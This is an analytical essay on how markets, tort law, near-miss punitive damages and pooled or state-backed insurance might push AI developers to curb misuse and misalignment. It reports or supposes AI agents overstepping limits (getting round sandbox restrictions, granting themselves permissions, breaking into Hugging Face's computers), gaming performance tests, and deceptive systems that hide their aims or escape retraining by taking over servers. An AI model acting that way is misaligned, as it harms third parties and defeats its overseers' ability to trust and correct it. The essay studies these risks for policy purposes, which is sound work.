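In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they believe that safety helped determine which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Three companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because car crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, it is much harder to trace social harms to a social media company's algorithm, and the market did much less for safety in that industry.

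### Customers punish the misalignment they can see

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument well, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI could withhold the model only because testing revealed the fault.

Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which a test failed to detect the behaviour it was designed to find. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, but copied quickly outside it. They were far too simple to plan this, but because the program deleted every fast copier it detected, the only ones that survived were those it couldn't detect.

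Customers could select AI systems in much the same way. Imagine 100 systems, of which 80 do what their users want, 15 openly disobey, and 5 behave well only until they have enough power to do something else. If customers reject the 15, they remove three quarters of the misaligned systems but leave the five most dangerous in use. Each of those five would earn as much as an obedient system until it turned on its users.

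Shah thinks that if misaligned AI ever causes human extinction, it will almost certainly do so through deception. If he is right, customers can't punish the kind of misalignment most likely to kill everyone. He is still fairly optimistic, because he expects systems to be caught in smaller deceptions first and researchers to investigate those cases. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah added that developers were training models on tasks lasting a week at most. This should teach models to seek quick rewards, not to pursue ambitious plans over many years. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it.

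These are good reasons to think developers could find hidden misalignment, but they also need a reason to pay for the search. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 blog post *Want to win the AGI race?* suggests one. He expected the public and governments to become so alarmed that nobody could release a system widely thought to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. To win the race, a company would then have to show convincingly that its system was safe. One reader replied that companies would solve the problems that kept them from selling their systems, and might then fool themselves into thinking the systems were safe when they only appeared to be.

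So far the reader has the stronger argument. Anthropic released two new models in November 2026, although Dario Amodei estimates the risk from AI as a whole at 10% or more.

Customers may also buy a system they know is misaligned. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace imagines a buyer who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The buyer believes that the AI has its own aims and that people are gradually losing control of the world to such systems. But one purchase makes hardly any difference to that, so the buyer hires the AI and saves $9,900. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar pattern across whole societies, with companies, governments and individuals adopting AI because it helps them in the short term.

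Businesses already seem willing to accept some disobedience from AI agents. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's disclosure about models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions they didn't have. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to check their insurance, contracts and controls rather than stop using AI agents.

### Can prices restrain a misaligned system?

A misaligned agent also wastes its owner's money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use this capacity for productive work or divert some of it to a task that its owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. If it has capacity A and diverts b, it chooses b to maximise

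m · Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the score that the agent gets from the unwanted task. With probability q, a disaster hits all firms and leaves them only a fraction ρ of their income. The share of profit that survives on average is therefore

m = 1 − q + ρq

In this model, diversion partly limits itself. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers alongside them, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Agents put some value on profit, so they have more reason to do that work.

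But diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which weakens the restraint. Suppose one more unit of computing could either do useful work that adds $100 to profit or get the agent a test score it values as much as $97 of profit. If there is no risk of disaster, the agent does the useful work. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income, m is 0.95 and the work is worth only $95, but the test score is still worth $97, so the agent games the test. Each firm is too small to affect q by itself, so its owner ignores the extra risk its agents create for everyone else.

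Having every firm check its agents more closely doesn't always help, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable, which gives agents more reason to divert. Pinter finds that moving a little money from computing capacity to checking can work better.

Pinter also asked several AI models for realistic numbers, and their central estimates implied that the agent would divert little. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured most of these quantities. The result also depends on the agent valuing its owner's profit. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

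### Who gets hurt

An agent's owner pays when the agent wastes the owner's computing power, but may pay nothing when it breaks into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. The report's example is the misuse of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned agent that slightly harms each of 50,000 small businesses, none of which knows where the harm came from.

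Misuse sometimes hurts the developer's customers. A thief might hide instructions in a web page that trick a company's AI agent into sending him the company's passwords. The company can then switch to a developer whose agent is harder to fool.

Some misuse would also harm the developer. Carlsmith's example of harm that decision-makers can't escape is a doomsday virus, whose makers have a strong incentive not to let it out. If a terrorist misused AI to engineer such a virus, it would endanger an AI company's founder as much as one made by a misaligned system would.

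A developer's leaders might even benefit from one kind of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that whoever controls a sufficiently powerful and obedient system could use it to take control of humanity. If the developer's own leaders did this, they would gain power rather than share everyone else's fate, so fear of that fate wouldn't stop them.

### Misuse can be a scandal

People who misuse AI rarely take all the blame. Dozens of people are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although a person carried it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that misuse can also bring bad publicity and strict regulation, which give companies some reason to prevent it. Anthropic told investors that it would suffer if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse, according to Boston 25 News. In September the company announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance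 and research that could have led to biological weapons.

Fear of scandal can stop a release. Shah told Wiblin that before every launch Google DeepMind tests whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and won't launch it if the results are bad enough. He also advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety rather than hostile to it. The companies do care, but a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage other parts of the model, so they can make only a few such changes at a time. They will probably start with the changes that prevent scandals in the near term.

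Much misuse never becomes a scandal, because nobody can connect it to a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. The recipient usually can't tell whether a human or a model wrote it, or which company's model it was. A developer therefore loses no more business over such fraud than over misalignment that nobody has noticed.

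### Four sizes of harm from two causes

The table uses the earlier example of a developer with $200 billion of recoverable assets and shows what would still give that developer a reason to prevent each harm.

| Harm | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Damages, if victims win; a small premium; customers, if they are hurt or there is a scandal | Damages, with better odds for victims; a small premium; customers, if they can see the fault |
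| $200 billion | Damages, up to everything the developer owns; loss of customers, if the public blames the developer | Damages, up to everything the developer owns; loss of most customers |
| $10 trillion | Damages for at most 2% of the harm; loss of the business; a slight fear of death | Damages for at most 2% of the harm; loss of the business; a slight fear of death |
| Human extinction | Fear of death | Fear of death |

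In the earlier example of negligence law, victims of misuse had a 15% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $300 million after a $2 billion attack. A $50 million insurance policy covers only 2.5% of the harm, so its premium is also small. If the attack hurts strangers, customers have little reason to leave unless it causes a scandal. Avoiding his own risk of dying is worth only about $340 to the founder.

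If a misaligned system does the same damage, victims have a 26% chance of winning and the developer expects to pay $520 million. The insurance policy and the founder's risk of dying matter as little as before, but the loss of customers may matter much more. If the system deleted customers' files, many of them would leave, as would others who feared being next. If it attacked strangers, some customers would take that as a warning and others would keep using it.

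For a harm of $200 billion, expected damages are $30 billion for misuse and $52 billion for misalignment. Insurance and fear of death are both too small to matter. The developer's owners could also lose the $800 billion of future profits assumed earlier, which is more than the harm. They probably would lose those profits after a misalignment disaster, because few customers would want to keep running the system that caused it. After a misuse disaster, the product would still work just as well for honest customers, so the company might survive if governments allowed it to.

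For a $10 trillion harm, expected damages are 0.3% of the harm for misuse and 0.5% for misalignment. Governments would probably shut the company down in either case, and the lost profits would add eight percentage points, bringing the share of the harm the developer bears to 8.3% for misuse and 8.5% for misalignment. Insurance makes no visible difference, and the founder's fear for his own life is equivalent to a cost of about $1.7 million.

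Only fear of death gives the developer a reason to prevent human extinction. Its founder would die whether a terrorist or a misaligned system caused the extinction, so he has the same reason to prevent either.

Damages therefore cover a somewhat larger share of the harm from misalignment than from misuse when the harm is small, and very little of the harm from either when it is enormous. With these figures, the share is 1.7 times as large for misalignment. But it falls by a factor of 50 for both as the harm grows from $200 billion to $10 trillion. The chances of winning are invented, but the cause would matter as much as the size does here only if victims of misalignment were 50 times as likely to win as victims of misuse.

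For smaller harms, a developer's commercial reason to prevent the harm often depends more on who is hurt than on whether the cause is misuse or misalignment. For example, a developer has a stronger commercial reason to stop thieves from tricking its agent into revealing customers' passwords, which is misuse, than to stop the agent from breaking into a stranger's computer on its own, which is misalignment.

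### Which risk will remain larger?

The better-priced risk can still be the larger one, if it is harder to reduce. In the earlier model, where k measures how well safety spending works, a developer that expects to pay L after a disaster stops spending when the risk reaches

1/(kL)

For the $10 trillion disaster, suppose L includes only expected damages, which are $30 billion for misuse and $52 billion for misalignment no matter how careful the developer is. If k is 1 per $1 billion for both, the developer leaves a 3.3% risk from misuse and a 1.9% risk from misalignment. But if safety spending is only half as effective against misalignment as against misuse, the risk from misalignment rises to 3.8%, exceeding the risk from misuse.

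Misuse could remain the larger risk because the work that makes AI systems sell also makes them easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques give people finer control over what a system does. Training a model to follow complicated instructions reliably makes it more useful to both hospitals and terrorists. They don't think this is inevitable, and suggest research on making systems more robust as one way to avoid it. But customers pay for models that follow instructions, and any new user might misuse them. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back from the rare user who wants to start a pandemic.

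The argument that misalignment could do more harm starts from the fact that many people besides the developer work to prevent misuse. Police look for terrorists, email filters catch fraud, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping biological weapons when somebody tries to buy the materials. These defences don't depend on what the developer expects to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor think they would also work against misaligned systems. That seems right for an agent that sends phishing emails, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that society could do little about a system that was already able to overpower it.

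A developer may also learn the wrong lessons from small accidents. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent harms small enough for a company to compensate might do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Hidden misalignment might be one reason to expect it. If a developer punishes a model whenever it catches the model lying, the model may become more honest, or it may only become harder to catch. In both cases the developer sees fewer lies, gets fewer complaints and has less reason to keep looking.

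For harms of a few billion dollars, misuse will probably remain the larger problem, because developers lose customers over visible misalignment and there will always be more scammers. For the largest harms, developers' incentives to prevent misuse and misalignment are too similar to determine which is the larger problem. That depends more on whether researchers can detect a system's hidden aims before it is powerful enough to act on them, and on whether the police and others can stop the few people who would use an obedient system for mass murder.

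## Punitive damages for near misses

After a $10 trillion disaster, victims could collect only a small part of their losses from the developer, and after human extinction nobody could collect anything. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident comes to trial. The developer would pay both for the harm it caused and for the risk it took of causing far more.

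A near miss here is an accident that does limited harm, which the developer can pay for, but that could have been a catastrophe or suggests that one is possible. Weil's example is an AI system that deceives and pressures people into joining a risky drug trial. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its misalignment so early. Weil supposes that 100 volunteers each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary compensation. He also supposes that a jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so each volunteer would also receive $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would owe this money even if it had been neither malicious nor reckless.

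Courts would have to decide which risks are too large for ordinary damages. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover.

### The formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for the punitive damages due to one claimant:

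S = N · (CP/CT) · (EP/EA)

N is the uninsurable harm expected from the developer's conduct. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how much preventing this claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. For precautions that halve the expected injury, EP is 1 if they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

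Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, so N is $1 billion. The only other danger is a 10% chance that the system breaks into a company's computers and does $100 million of damage, so CT is $10 million. If the break-in happens, CP is $100 million, ten times CT. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal, and the company receives $10 billion in punitive damages. Before the release, the developer had a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected payment was $1 billion, equal to N.

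The elasticities matter when a system can cause several kinds of accident. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system gives customers bad tax advice, costing them $100 million. CT is now $20 million. Precautions against break-ins do a lot to prevent the catastrophe (an elasticity of 0.9), while precautions against bad tax advice do little (0.1), and the average is 0.5. The victim of a break-in would receive $9 billion, and the customers given bad tax advice would receive $1 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in total, but 90% of that is for break-ins, where precautions do more to prevent the catastrophe.

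Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but says courts could estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. By that estimate, the company in the first example has suffered all the harm, so CP/CT is 1 and the award is only $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $100 million, a tenth of N. His drug trial example has the same flaw. The $2 billion award would be right only if the accident had been certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance, the award should be $20 billion.

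### When near misses are rare

The rarer the near miss, the larger the award has to be. For the developer with $200 billion of recoverable assets and an N of $1 billion:

| Chance of a near miss | Award that would charge the full risk | Most that claimants could collect | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
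| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $200 million |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $200 billion | $20 million |

If the chance of a near miss is below 0.5%, the developer is judgment-proof again. In the last row, the near miss is as unlikely as the catastrophe, and the developer bears 2% of the expected harm, the same share it would bear if the court waited for the catastrophe before awarding damages.

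Even the second row is too optimistic, because it assumes the developer has been careful. In the earlier model of safety spending, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 only if the developer spends the ideal $6.9 billion. Adding $1 billion in expected punitive damages brings its costs to $7.9 billion. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 1% under either budget. If the developer spends only $3.0 billion on safety, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% and N is $50 billion. The right award would then be $5 trillion, but the developer can't lose more than $200 billion. It expects to lose $2 billion from a near miss and $1 billion from a catastrophe, for a total cost of $6.0 billion, so being careless is cheaper. With these figures, the developer would choose the ideal budget only if the chance of a near miss were about 2% or higher, even if courts got every number right.

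### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Courts will probably get some estimates wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says risks from the most advanced systems are extremely hard to estimate, partly because nobody understands well why those systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about how many people would want to misuse them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely.

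Weil suggests using two sets of safety tests for each route to catastrophe, one to estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking that route and the other to estimate the chance that it would if it could. For example, if there is a 2% chance that a system can take over outside servers and copy itself, and a 0.5% chance that it would if it could, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from the tested routes gives a minimum for N, since testers will miss some routes.

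The jury should use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time of release. Experts may use the accident to choose which routes to examine, but Weil says they shouldn't raise their estimates merely because it happened. In the AXRP interview he allows the accident a little more influence, because the way a system fails can reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors who have just heard from 100 injured volunteers may struggle to apply that distinction.

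Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can require a cheap and obviously useful precaution without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

He also says in the interview that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That is true of small awards but not of awards larger than the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $150 billion, but half of juries would award $50 billion and half $250 billion. The average award is right, but the developer can pay only $200 billion, so it expects to pay $125 billion on average.

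The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A court would count how many danger signs from a list applied to the accident, and the damages would rise steeply with that number. Weil finds this arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight, and because some signs, such as whether a system was improving itself, are matters of degree. He would accept a fixed formula if somebody found a good one, but doesn't think anybody has.

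Trout's most damaging objection is that these awards would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal", and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The example above supports him. If a developer spends $50 million on lawyers and experts who persuade the jury to halve its estimate of N, it saves $5 billion. It spends this money only if a near miss happens, so the expected cost is $5 million. Halving the risk of catastrophe would also halve the punitive damages the developer expects to pay, but in the model it would cost about $690 million. Claimants with $10 billion at stake would hire good experts too, which should make the jury harder to mislead, but the developer knows far more about its own system.

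### Preventing the small accident but not the large one

A developer might stop small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil worries about this too, and designed the formula to prevent it. Suppose the developer halves the chance of a break-in from 10% to 5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. CT also halves, so the award doubles to $20 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, though it saves some ordinary compensation.

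This protection fails once near misses are so rare that the developer couldn't pay the award. Beyond that point, making near misses rarer saves the developer money, and if it eliminates them it pays nothing. The protection also depends on courts using expected harm for CT. If they used the harm actually done, the award would stay at $1 billion, and halving the chance of a break-in would halve the developer's expected bill.

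Developers could avoid the damages more cheaply by knowing less about the risks, or at least by writing less down. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and near-miss damages could make this worse. If an internal memo put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award could rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. Weil's definition of N covers both what the developer knew and what it should have known, but claimants would find it hard to prove what the developer would have learned from research it never did. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate properly.

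Very large awards could also give victims less reason to avoid injury. Someone who would receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury might even seek it out. Weil's paper discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That would reduce the problem, but if nearly all the money went to the fund, victims would have little reason to turn down a modest private settlement, and the developer might never have to pay for the larger risk.

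### Catastrophes without a warning

Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller incidents, and in *The limits of liability*, Weil accepts that his proposal wouldn't work against uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. The proposal needs only a high chance of one warning incident before the catastrophe. If developers expect to pay for near misses and work hard enough to avoid them, there might never be a case. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, thought ten cases would still be much better than one, since some victims won't sue and juries differ.

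Weil gives reasons to expect some warnings from misaligned systems. One system might deceive people because it cares only about completing its drug trial, and not mind if they find out afterwards. Another might scam people to gain resources and take over a server before somebody shuts it down. It might try this too early because it expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and the developer doesn't know in advance which it has built.

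These are reasons to expect near misses from clumsy or impatient systems, but not from a system that hides its aims until it can act on them. The elasticities would also be misleading for such a system, because training that stopped its small deceptions might not prevent the large one.

Misuse raises a different problem, which is that even a very near miss may injure nobody. Suppose the police arrest a man who has used a model to plan an epidemic, a day before he releases the virus. Nobody has been injured, so CP is zero and so are the punitive damages. When misuse does injure people, the elasticity is usually low, because a safeguard against phishing emails, for example, will hardly ever stop a biological attack. The formula would work best after a failed attack, for example if the man had made a weak toxin with the model's help and put three people in hospital. Safeguards that would have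 stopped him might also have prevented a much worse attack, so the elasticity would be high. But the developer could still argue that the crime was the man's own choice, and if the court agreed, the developer would owe neither compensation nor punitive damages.

### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July, which no user had ordered, looks like the kind of near miss Weil had in mind. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose Hugging Face lost $20 million and that, when OpenAI ran the test, it should have foreseen a 20% chance of such a break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. N is then $100 million and CT is $4 million. With an average elasticity, Hugging Face would receive $500 million in punitive damages on top of $20 million for its loss.

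OpenAI could argue that the agents were pursuing only a better test score and would have stopped there. Weil accepts that a developer might not have risked anything very bad if it could show it had been highly confident that its system's goals were narrow, but he doubts that developers usually could. OpenAI would have trouble showing this about agents that had just done something it hadn't intended. The elasticity would depend on the precaution, since better isolation would also help contain a more ambitious system, while blocking access to Hugging Face alone would not.

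Nobody has asked a court for these damages. The prospect of $500 million might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue despite its limited resources, because American lawyers often work for a share of what they win. The false tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police is a less promising case, because it did little or no harm that a court could compensate, whatever it revealed about the agent.

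Repeated incidents would also require courts to coordinate. If OpenAI should have expected five break-ins of this size from the same conduct, CT would be $100 million and each victim should receive $20 million in punitive damages. But if five juries in five states each ordered OpenAI to pay the whole $100 million, it would pay $500 million, five times the correct amount.

### What American law allows

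Under existing law, courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer might well owe them if it knew of a highly significant risk of the harm and released the model anyway. But a developer that honestly thought its system was safe would usually not owe them, even if its carelessness had put millions of people at risk.

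The US Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that punitive damages far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would rarely satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment. The $10 billion award in the example is 100 times the compensation, and the award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times. A cap of nine times compensation would cut the $10 billion to $900 million. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $90 million for a risk that costs everyone else $1 billion.

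Weil can point to some precedents for high ratios. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, and several of the justices relied partly on the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But the court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the claimant counts. A catastrophe might have killed the volunteers in the drug trial too, but almost all of N is harm to other people. This seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because the whole calculation is based on that harm.

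Weil thinks a statute could help by giving developers clear notice of what they might owe. Such notice would probably answer the complaint that a huge award came as a surprise, but not necessarily the objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to make the payment a civil penalty owed to the state, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

Extinction raises an odder difficulty, because damages for a death usually leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it and mainly compensate surviving relatives. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, no relatives would survive, and the damages that Weil wants to bring forward would be zero. He doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislatures to change it.

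*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) makes a less radical proposal that avoids some of these problems. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from events that caused, or "easily could have caused", catastrophic losses. They would pay for the harm done in a near miss but not for the harm that could have followed. Courts wouldn't have to estimate N, but the damages wouldn't reflect the uninsurable risk.

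Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make a change as large as allowing near-miss damages, and that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, although they might prefer his idea to a ban on advanced AI. He was still presenting it as a proposal in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish a retitled version of his paper in 2027. The liability bills described earlier, including the one he helped to design, deal with harm that has already happened. As of December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted near-miss damages, so developers have little reason to expect to pay them.

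## Pooled, tradable and state-backed cover for catastrophic losses

A developer would pay near-miss damages only after an accident and a trial. Other proposals would collect money before anything goes wrong, or make somebody else pay once the developer has run out of money. Several of them copy the nuclear power industry, where one accident can also cost more than the responsible company owns.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

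American electricity companies at first refused to invest in nuclear plants because an accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that a plant's owner now pays for $500 million of private insurance at each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, wherever it happened, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion of cover. A 5% surcharge could bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

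Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) explains. By 2018 no accident had used up the private insurance, so the shared pool had never been used. European cover is much smaller. According to Tran, the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, sets minimum layers of €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the state and €300 million from several states together.

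The private insurance gives owners some reward for care. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells it, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. The shared pool does not reward care, because every large reactor is charged the same amount, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) points out.

Trout wants frontier AI developers to have limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes. The law would cap what a developer owes, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, and they could sue only the developer, not its cloud provider or the business that used the system. A statute would define the events covered, perhaps by the size of the loss, the damage to critical infrastructure or the use of a biological weapon. Including biological weapons would extend the liability to misuse.

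Developers would also have to buy insurance. For the narrow mandate described earlier, Trout suggests limits of about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for biological attacks or infrastructure failures. After talking to insurers, he thinks a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. The government could then threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly through a joint underwriting association.

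At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, while the fair premium at a 0.5% yearly risk is $10 million. For the developer with $200 billion of recoverable assets, the policy would add 1% to what victims could collect. In the earlier model of safety spending, that would lead the developer to spend only about $10 million more on safety. Any larger benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

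Trout expects insurers to set premiums by crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations, because they will struggle to tell which developers are more careful. Such premiums would give a developer a reason to scale back its risky business, but not to make it safer.

The required cover could also grow with a model's capability. A legislature might demand $2 billion of cover for today's frontier models and $20 billion for models trained with ten times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The largest requirement would then fall on the systems likely to do the most harm, which are also the ones insurers are least willing to cover. If nobody sold the insurance, the requirement would amount to a ban. Trout calls halting AI for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", though people who think the next generation of models is too dangerous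 to build might disagree. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who know fairly well what to look for, inspectors at an AI company may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

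### Is a cap on liability a subsidy?

A liability cap is a subsidy if the company could have paid more, because the company keeps the profits from a risky activity while victims or taxpayers bear part of the cost.

If Congress gave AI developers the nuclear industry's liability cap, the developer with $200 billion could lose only $16.3 billion. In the earlier model, it would cut its safety spending from $3.0 billion to about $0.5 billion, and the risk of the $10 trillion disaster would rise from 0.5% to 6.1%.

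Trout's cap would be well above what the developer could pay. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap that high would barely reduce victims' compensation in practice, and compulsory insurance leaves them better off. He also argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less but probably not make them more careful, because extra spending on precautions has little further effect on such rare disasters.

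The earlier model assumes that further spending keeps reducing the risk, so a developer that faced the full $10 trillion would spend another $3.9 billion and cut the risk to 0.01%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. But even if Trout is right about care, society needs a developer to do less if its release would earn $10 billion and cause $50 billion of expected harm. Trout also wants to keep premiums affordable because of AI's wider benefits, but a cap is a poorly targeted subsidy because it is worth most to the developers that take the largest risks.

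Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because victims couldn't sue a rich partner of the developer, such as the one with $800 billion in the earlier example. But insurers wouldn't have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies, so they could offer the developer more cover.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurers could probably cover an AI disaster costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but losses above about $50 billion are nearly uninsurable, according to Trout and colleagues. Governments tend to pay for such disasters because they can't credibly commit to leaving the victims without help. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the state charge developers for this protection in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

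In the example, the state would take on the $9.8 trillion that the developer couldn't pay. The fair fee is $49 billion if the risk is 0.5%, and $980 million if it is 0.01%. If the fee fell as the system became safer, the developer would spend the ideal $6.9 billion on safety and release the system only if it expected to earn more than about $7.9 billion, the full expected cost to society. Like a petrol tax, the fee would affect the developer's decision even if the state never paid a victim.

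To set the fee, a government agency would put a value on the damage from each kind of disaster and then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it was. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted on average that only 15% would, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. People tend to give higher estimates than others do of how common their own opinion is, so the answer a respondent expects to be surprisingly common is usually the one she believes.

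A developer would still gain by understating the risk if that lowered its fee, so Trout would ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developers could agree to understate the risk together, but each would be tempted to break the agreement and raise its rivals' fees. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most respondents were independent experts.

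The survey lets developers say how dangerous they think their systems are without revealing how those systems work. But it rewards agreement, and nobody can check the answers against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If most experts made the same mistake, they would still collect their bonuses. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

A more serious problem is that the fee might not depend on how careful a developer is. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which might reward developers only for training smaller models. If the fee were fixed at $49 billion, a developer that expected to earn $10 billion from its system would cancel the system, while one that expected to earn $60 billion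 would pay the fee, spend its usual $3.0 billion on safety and leave the risk at 0.5%. To make the second developer more careful, the survey would have to ask about its safeguards.

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research that all developers need, through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. The total funding for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If five developers each gave $4 million, the project would receive (5 × √4)², or $100 million, of which $80 million would be public money. If one developer gave the full $20 million, the project would receive no public money. The scheme could pay for the $100 million safety technique in the earlier example, which no single company had a reason to fund.

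### Could a government keep the fee high?

Halving a $49 billion fee would save the developer $24.5 billion, so it could afford to spend heavily on lobbying. The survey would make it harder for politicians to choose a convenient probability, but the agency would still choose the experts, the questions, the size of model covered and the value of the damage. Pricing the disaster at $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion would roughly halve the fee without changing anyone's estimate of the probability.

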